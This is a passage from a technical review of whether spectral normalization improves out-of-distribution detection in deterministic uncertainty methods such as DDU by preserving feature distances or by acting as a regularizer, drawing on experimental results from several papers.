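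However, the condition is not strong enough, as a small example shows. Take the four-pixel images $x = (5, 2, -2, 2)$ and $y = (0, 0, -1, 0)$, and downsample by four so that only the average remains. The averages are 1.75 and −0.25, a difference of 2. The next strongest frequency in the difference has a strength of 1.5, so the low band is dominant. Now let $g$ apply ReLU and multiply by −8/9, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 8/9. The outputs are

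$$f(x) = \left(\tfrac{5}{9}, \tfrac{2}{9}, -2, \tfrac{2}{9}\right), \qquad f(y) = (0, 0, -1, 0)$$

Both average −0.25, so the block has erased the entire low-frequency difference, although under the theorem at least a ninth of it should remain. The proof is mistaken in how it treats ReLU, because it adds up the strengths of waves as if they could not reinforce or cancel one another.

A corrected theorem would still not cover DDU. Smith and colleagues point out that dominance has to hold at every intermediate layer, which they don't prove, and that the caps used in practice are above one. Their result also concerns the final feature map, which in a Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 channels with 8 × 8 positions each. The network averages each channel over its 64 positions to get its 640 features, which keeps only the channel's lowest frequency.

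### Measurements in trained networks

Although these proofs fail, SN may still help preserve distances in practice, and there is some evidence from toy data that it does. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks with and without SN on "two moons", a dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The network without SN placed familiar and unfamiliar points close together, and SN improved the separation. But the inputs had two dimensions and the hidden layers had 128, so the network never had to discard dimensions. They also plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that does not reproduce distances faithfully. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional demonstration, in which an unconstrained network squeezes the plane almost into a line, but they add residual connections and SN together, so the demonstration does not isolate the effect of SN.

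Smith and colleagues made more direct measurements on images. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 without SN and with SN at six coefficients from 0.9 to 9, five times per setting. They then checked, for pairs of CIFAR-10 images, whether the low-frequency difference between the outputs of $g$ was smaller than the low-frequency difference between the inputs to the block. If it is smaller, $g$ cannot cancel the difference that the shortcut carries.

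In every block, 100% of the pairs passed (to two decimal places), both with every SN coefficient and without SN. The dominance condition held for only 66% of input pairs, and for fewer than 20% in some blocks of the networks without SN. So the blocks preserved coarse differences far more often than you would expect from the theorem's assumptions, and there were no failures for SN to correct. This favours the view that residual connections are enough.

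Results for smaller networks were less uniform. In the second block of networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, 86% of pairs passed without SN and 100% passed with a cap of 3. In the first block of networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 60% passed without SN and 69% with a cap of 3, but the 25 runs varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. With caps below one, every pair passed on both datasets. Smith and colleagues also ran the check during training. Networks with looser caps often failed at first but mostly passed by the end. They could not explain this change theoretically.

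The check was pass-or-fail, so a block that cancels 99% of a difference passes just like one that cancels 1%. The pairs were also drawn from the kind of images the networks had trained on, whereas feature collapse concerns unfamiliar images. Unlike DDU's networks, these had batch normalization between the blocks and a blurring filter in the shortcuts.

Smith and colleagues also searched for collapse. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, they took many small random steps, each adjusted to barely change the distance from the original features. The table shows how far the features had moved once the image had moved about 4.47 units. It also gives each setting's accuracy and OOD detection AUROC, both as percentages.

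| SN coefficient | Feature movement | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 94.54 | 93.47 | 86.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 94.64 | 91.66 | 86.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 94.85 | 93.27 | 87.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 95.75 | 94.07 | 89.74 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 95.54 | 92.97 | 89.22 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 95.60 | 92.31 | 89.72 |
| No SN | 0.67 | 95.49 | 95.64 | 90.16 |

Tighter caps made collapse harder to produce. Compared with no SN, a cap of 3 increased the feature movement by about 12%, and caps below one increased it by 30% to 37%. This is the best evidence here that SN helps preserve distances in image classifiers, and the effect appears even at a cap of 3, which is too loose for the guarantee to apply. But these are raw distances, which would also increase if SN only made all the features larger, and that would not change the Gaussian density score. Dividing the movement by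 the spread of the training features would rule this out.

When Smith and colleagues inserted low-pass filters after every block to enforce the dominance condition, they could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged. The filters greatly reduced accuracy, so this is not yet a practical way to obtain the guarantee.

The last two columns are a problem for the distance argument because the networks without SN had the highest AUROC on both OOD sets. On SVHN the results varied too much between runs for a firm ranking, but on CIFAR-100 the networks with caps below one scored about three points lower than those without SN. The networks with caps below one come closest to meeting the guarantee's conditions, and their features moved the most in the search. They were also up to one percentage point less accurate, which may account for part of the lower AUROC. Smith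 and colleagues do not name the score behind these AUROCs, so the result may not carry over to Gaussian density.

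## Whether spectral normalization acts as an ordinary regularizer

A regularizer is a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. If SN improves the Gaussian density score only by acting as a regularizer, it should also help scores that ignore feature density, and another well-tuned regularizer should produce a similar gain. Mukhoti and colleagues credit the "regularizing effect of spectral normalisation" with making Lee and colleagues' extra steps unnecessary. By "regularizing effect" they mean that SN makes the feature map approximately bi-Lipschitz. But they want the upper bound on the map's sensitivity for the usual reason for regularizing, which is that a network that reacts too strongly to small changes in its input may generalize poorly.

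### Softmax entropy and accuracy in the same networks

Softmax entropy depends on the same features as the density score, but not on how densely the training features surround an input. The table shows how SN changes each score's AUROC in Mukhoti and colleagues' Wide-ResNets.

| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax entropy without SN | Softmax entropy with SN | Change | Change in density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
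| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.44 | 94.05 | −0.39 | +1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | 90.02 | +0.63 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | 89.07 | +0.65 | +0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.42 | 85.37 | +7.95 | −0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | 82.57 | +1.04 | +5.00 |

For CIFAR-10 networks, SN helps softmax entropy slightly more than it helps density on both near-OOD sets. This holds even after allowing for the density score starting closer to 100%, since SN removes about 6% of softmax entropy's wrongly ordered pairs on these sets and 4% to 5% of the density score's. So the near-OOD gains on CIFAR-10 show no benefit specific to density, as the training explanation predicts.

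A softmax gain doesn't by itself refute the distance argument, though, because less feature collapse could improve both scores. If a network stops mapping an unfamiliar image into the middle of a class cluster, it is also less likely to classify that image confidently.

The result for CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN fits the distance argument better. The density score improves by almost six standard errors, while softmax entropy shows no gain. (Its small drop is within the noise, since the ± value for the networks without SN is already 0.43.)

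With CIFAR-100 training, the SVHN result is reversed, and SN removes 35% of the wrongly ordered pairs for softmax entropy but none for the density score. Even if the ± value with SN were twice the 0.57 reported without it, the softmax gain would be more than six standard errors. If SN had moved the SVHN images away from the CIFAR-100 clusters, the density score should have improved too, because it uses the same features. The singular covariance matrices could have hidden such an improvement, but a change in how the last layer converts features into probabilities seems a simpler explanation.

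Some of the 7.95 points may also reflect the Wide-ResNet's unusually low softmax baseline on this pair. SNGP, which also uses SN, shows a similar contrast between the two training sets. On SVHN, its predictive entropy scored far above the plain softmax network after CIFAR-100 training (85.71%) but slightly below it after CIFAR-10 training (94.0%).

SN also affects classification differently on the two training sets. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises from 80.26% to 80.98%, a gain of more than eight standard errors, whereas accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 96%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, falls from 4.62% to 4.10% on CIFAR-100 and stays at 0.85% on CIFAR-10. This pattern fits an ordinary regularizer, which normally helps more with 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, than with 5,000, as in CIFAR-10. The networks with SN may also have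 had DDU's modified residual blocks, so SN may not account for all of the improvement.

But SN improved the CIFAR-10 networks' density scores on all three OOD sets without improving accuracy or calibration, so if it helped there as a regularizer, it did so without the usual benefits to the classifier.

### Replacing spectral normalization with weight decay

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, published by Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues in August 2026, includes the most direct test of a substitute for spectral normalization in an appendix. The networks tested perform regression on tables of measurements rather than image classification, and none of the methods fits a Gaussian to each class.

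The advantage of this setting is that the correct uncertainty is known. Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated new targets from random functions with known noise. They drew the functions from one of three sources: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees, or small neural networks with random weights. Given the training sample, they could then work out which functions remain plausible. If a network predicts $\hat a(x)$ and the plausible functions have values $f(x)$, its true uncertainty from lack of knowledge is

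$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat a(x) - f(x))^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + \left(\hat a(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right)^2$$

They call the left-hand side posterior excess risk. It adds the network's error to the posterior variance, $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$, which depends only on the data. They judge each method by the rank correlation between its uncertainty estimates and the true posterior excess risk.

They fitted eight methods in three ways: without SN, with SN, and with strong weight decay instead of SN. For SN they searched coefficients from 0.5 to 3, and for weight decay they searched strengths from 0.01, where the ordinary search stops, to 1. They retuned all the other settings each time. With 13 datasets, three sources of functions and five seeds, each method had 195 paired comparisons.

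The table gives the average changes relative to the networks without SN. "Preservation" is the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances for the closest quarter of input pairs. "Error" is the ratio of the new prediction error to the old one, so 0.48 means the error fell by 52%.

| Method | Risk: SN | Risk: weight decay | Variance: SN | Variance: weight decay | Preservation: SN | Preservation: weight decay | Error: SN | Error: weight decay |
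|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 | +0.077 | +0.033 | +0.172 | +0.021 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Function-space Laplace | +0.108 | +0.046 | +0.092 | +0.041 | +0.155 | −0.013 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| DEUP | +0.108 | +0.020 | +0.258 | +0.023 | +0.345 | +0.012 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Evidential network | +0.109 | +0.023 | +0.154 | +0.035 | +0.184 | −0.024 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| SWAG | −0.080 | −0.016 | −0.135 | −0.012 | +0.237 | +0.041 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
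| Dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | −0.002 | −0.023 | +0.244 | +0.045 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | −0.021 | −0.025 | +0.179 | +0.025 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Bagging | −0.026 | −0.035 | −0.065 | −0.060 | +0.150 | −0.029 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

For the first four methods, which compute uncertainty from a single network's features, SN raised the correlation with posterior risk by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay raised it by less than half as much. SN improved distance preservation in all eight methods, while weight decay left it practically unchanged.

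This is some evidence against the training explanation, but weight decay was a weaker regularizer than SN here, even at high strengths. SN cut the prediction error of the first four methods by more than half, while weight decay cut it by 9% to 36%. A regularizer that reduced the error as much as SN might have recovered more of the gain. The tuning procedure also chose deeper networks with SN. For function-space Laplace, networks averaged 2.6 residual blocks with SN and 1.4 without.

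The gain in correlation with posterior risk is also hard to interpret because the target changes with the network. As predictions improve, the squared error in the formula shrinks and the target moves closer to posterior variance, which these methods track more easily. SN could therefore raise the correlation without improving the uncertainty estimate. The correlation with posterior variance avoids this problem, and SN raised it too, by 0.08 to 0.26.

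The other four methods measure disagreement, either between several networks or between random variations of one network. They work as a control, much as softmax entropy does for DDU. SN lowered their prediction error by 17% to 38% and improved their distance preservation. But none of their uncertainty estimates got noticeably better and SWAG's got clearly worse, so a better fit doesn't automatically improve a network's uncertainty estimates.

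### Separating preserved distances from a better fit

To find out how SN helped, Wizgall and colleagues put the changes from SN and from weight decay into one regression:

$$\Delta\rho = \beta_{\text{pres}}\,\Delta\text{pres} + \beta_{\text{fit}}\,\Delta\log(\text{error}) + \beta_{\text{SN}}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SN}] + \beta_{\text{depth}}\,\Delta\text{depth} + \alpha_{\text{dataset}}$$

Here $\Delta\rho$ is the change in the quality of the uncertainty estimates, $\mathbb{1}[\text{SN}]$ is 1 for networks with SN, and $\alpha_{\text{dataset}}$ accounts for differences between datasets. If SN works by preserving distances, $\beta_{\text{pres}}$ should be positive and $\beta_{\text{SN}}$ should be near zero, because preservation already explains the benefit. If SN works by improving the fit, $\beta_{\text{fit}}$ should be strongly negative, since a lower error is better.

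For posterior variance, the preservation coefficient was 0.40 for last-layer Laplace (95% interval 0.20 to 0.52) and 0.51 for function-space Laplace (0.22 to 0.78). All coefficients are in standard deviations. The fit coefficients were −0.30 and −0.26, respectively, and the remaining effect of spectral normalization itself was indistinguishable from zero. Preserved distances account for more of the gain than fit does, but fit still contributes. Across all eight methods, the preservation coefficient was 0.15 and clearly positive, while the fit coefficient of −0.08 could be due to chance.

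SN changes preservation far more than weight decay does, so it may be hard to separate preservation from SN's other effects in the regression. Wizgall and colleagues therefore also analyzed only the networks with SN. Among these, for equal changes in fit, each additional standard deviation of improvement in preservation was associated with a gain that was 0.44 standard deviations larger for last-layer Laplace and 0.64 larger for function-space Laplace.

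DEUP and the evidential network showed no such relation, although they gained the most on posterior variance. Wizgall and colleagues accept that preservation does not explain these two methods' gains. Some other effect of SN must explain them, and better training is an obvious candidate. Even for the Laplace methods, the evidence is correlational, because nobody changed preservation while holding everything else in the features fixed.

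All these networks have residual connections, but without SN, the deeper ones preserved distances less well. The rank correlation between depth and preservation was −0.57 across the eight methods, and SN restored more in the deeper networks. Residual connections alone were therefore not enough here, possibly because each block applies ReLU after adding the shortcut, which maps both −1 and −3 to zero. The identity shortcuts in a Wide-ResNet avoid this step.

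Without SN, every pair of images in Smith and colleagues' 12-block Wide-ResNets passed the test for preserved coarse differences. This result doesn't support Wizgall and colleagues' suggestion that SN might matter even more in networks larger than theirs, which had at most four blocks.

### How closely this resembles Gaussian density

Last-layer Laplace is more closely related to DDU's score than its name suggests. It keeps the trained features $h(x)$ and calculates how uncertain the last layer's weights are. With $\phi(x) = (h(x), 1)$, the uncertainty is

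$$\phi(x)^\top \left(\tau I + \Phi^\top V^{-1} \Phi\right)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one training point and $V$ is a diagonal matrix of the estimated noise variances. The number $\tau$ is the precision of the prior on the weights, so a larger value holds them closer to zero. Wizgall and colleagues chose the value, between 0.0001 and 10,000, that made the training data approximately most probable under the model. If the noise variance is the same value $v$ everywhere and $\tau$ is negligible, this becomes

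$$\frac{v}{n}\left[1 + (h(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu)\right]$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance of the training features. The method then ranks inputs by Mahalanobis distance, exactly as a Gaussian density score with a single class would. The noise did vary in the experiment, and $\tau$ may not have been negligible, so the match is only approximate. Still, the method most like DDU's score is one of the two for which preserved distances explain much of the gain, and that is the best support the distance argument gets from this experiment.

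The setting favours SN in ways that image classification doesn't. The networks had no normalization layers that could undo the cap. They also had little need to discard dimensions, because the wine data, for example, have 11 inputs and the networks were 32 to 512 units wide. Ordinary distance is also more meaningful for acidity and sulphur content than for pixels.

A test on the wine data shows the limits of preserving distance even here. Networks trained on white wines had to recognise red wines as unfamiliar. SN raised the AUROC of last-layer Laplace from 93.3% to 98.2%, the same as Mahalanobis distance achieves on the 11 raw measurements without a network. Wizgall and colleagues then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. On these, last-layer Laplace scored 42.4% without SN and 58.0% with it, while the deep ensemble reached 66.6%. A classifier trained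 on the red and white labels reached 95.4%, so the two kinds of wine still differed a great deal. SN helped with unfamiliar inputs that were far from the training data in the original measurements, but much less with those that were only unusual combinations of measurements.

### Constraints against collapse in image classifiers

In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) separated the effects of residual connections and SN by training image networks with no residual connections, with residual connections only, and with both. They used ResNet-18s for MNIST and CIFAR, and Wide-ResNets for Camelyon, a set of tissue images. They didn't use class Gaussians, but attached to each network either DUE's Gaussian process or NatPN, which fits a flexible density model called a normalizing flow to the features. The SN coefficients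 that worked best on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN.

Charpentier and colleagues first tried a toy problem with two clusters of points side by side. The vertical position doesn't help to separate the clusters, so a network can discard it, and points far above or below the clusters then look familiar. Residual connections largely prevented this. Adding spectral normalization with a loose cap changed the result little, and they attribute most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections.

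On real images, SN could improve OOD detection for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did not significantly improve it for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon. It also made the networks worse at classifying altered versions of familiar images, such as grey MNIST digits with one of the three colour channels removed. Colour information in a network's features can help detect that these digits are unusual, but the unfamiliar colour may also disrupt classification. This drop in accuracy is consistent with SN preserving information the task doesn't need. One would more often expect an ordinary regularizer to make a classifier less sensitive to such changes.

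Other training choices had much larger effects on the same kind of score. With a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, fitting NatPN's density model to frozen features, as in DDU, gave an average AUROC of 53.49% over five OOD sets, while continuing to train the features along with the density model gave 63.94%. Starting a ResNet-50 from ImageNet weights instead of CIFAR-100 weights raised NatPN's average from 76.91% to 89.08% and DUE's from 81.71% to 90.24%. ImageNet adds many images, so this change isn't directly comparable to adding SN. Still, these results show that feature-based scores depend strongly on training choices that aren't designed to preserve distances.

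### Normalizing the features instead

A much simpler change to training also improves results on DDU's own benchmark. In *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) added L2 normalization to ResNets, dividing each feature vector by its length. They trained the baseline networks for 350 epochs and the normalized ResNet-50s for 100. They report that a normalized ResNet-18 exceeded the baseline's average AUROC after only 60 epochs, though its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. Over 15 seeds, they report, normalization raised the AUROC of the worst run by 4.7 points for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50.

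Normalization does nothing to enforce the bi-Lipschitz condition. It turns the features (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, (0.6, 0.8). What it changes is how the network learns. If $u = z/\|z\|$ is the normalized feature vector, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(I - uu^\top\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $z$. Without normalization, a network can become more confident about a correctly classified image by lengthening the image's feature vector. With normalization, the vector's length has no effect, so training has to turn the vector towards the right class, which probably makes clusters form sooner.

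Haas and colleagues connect their result to neural collapse, which they found happens earlier with normalization. In neural collapse, late in training, the features of each class contract towards their class mean, the means spread out until they are equally far apart, and the last layer's weight vectors line up with the means. Neural collapse differs from feature collapse in that it concerns the training classes, not unfamiliar inputs.

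Whether contraction helps a density score depends on how much closer unfamiliar inputs also move to the class mean. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction and an unfamiliar image lies 0.3 from the class mean in that direction, which contributes 9 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If further training halves the standard deviation to 0.05 and reduces the image's deviation to 0.2, the contribution rises to 16. If the deviation falls to 0.1 instead, the contribution drops to 4, even though the cluster is equally tight.

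It isn't clear that this result counts against SN. If Haas and colleagues' networks all had SN, feature normalization adds something that SN doesn't provide. If none had it, a short training run with normalized features can beat a long ordinary one when neither uses SN. In either case, we can't tell what SN would have added to the same networks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that training matters than it is for any particular account of SN.

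SN made no detectable difference to the density scores of Mukhoti and colleagues' VGG-16s, which have no residual connections. However, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that L2 normalization strengthened neural collapse in a VGG-17, which also lacks them, and improved OOD detection by 3.83 points. A change to training can evidently help even when a network has no residual connections to protect, although the experiments differ in too many ways to compare the sizes of the effects.

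The same work finds that stronger neural collapse improves detection but makes features less useful for new tasks. Charpentier and colleagues found a similar trade-off but explained it in nearly the opposite way. They attribute the better detection to the network keeping more information, not to its classes contracting.

Later authors disagree about what normalization does. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites Haas and colleagues for the claim that features close to neural collapse make OOD detection harder and that normalization partly corrects this. The 2022 abstract by Haas and colleagues links early neural collapse to better detection. But in a follow-up, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that normalization frees the length of the feature vectors from the constraints of neural collapse and so preserves more information. They use that length as their novelty score instead of Gaussian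 density.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) is more directly relevant to Mahalanobis scores. It finds that CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, makes OOD detection worse. Detection works better with L2 normalization and Mahalanobis distances computed from several layers, without any penalty for spread-out clusters. Using several layers may account for part of that advantage. But the harm from CenterLoss counts against the simplest version of the training explanation, in which SN helps because it tightens the clusters.
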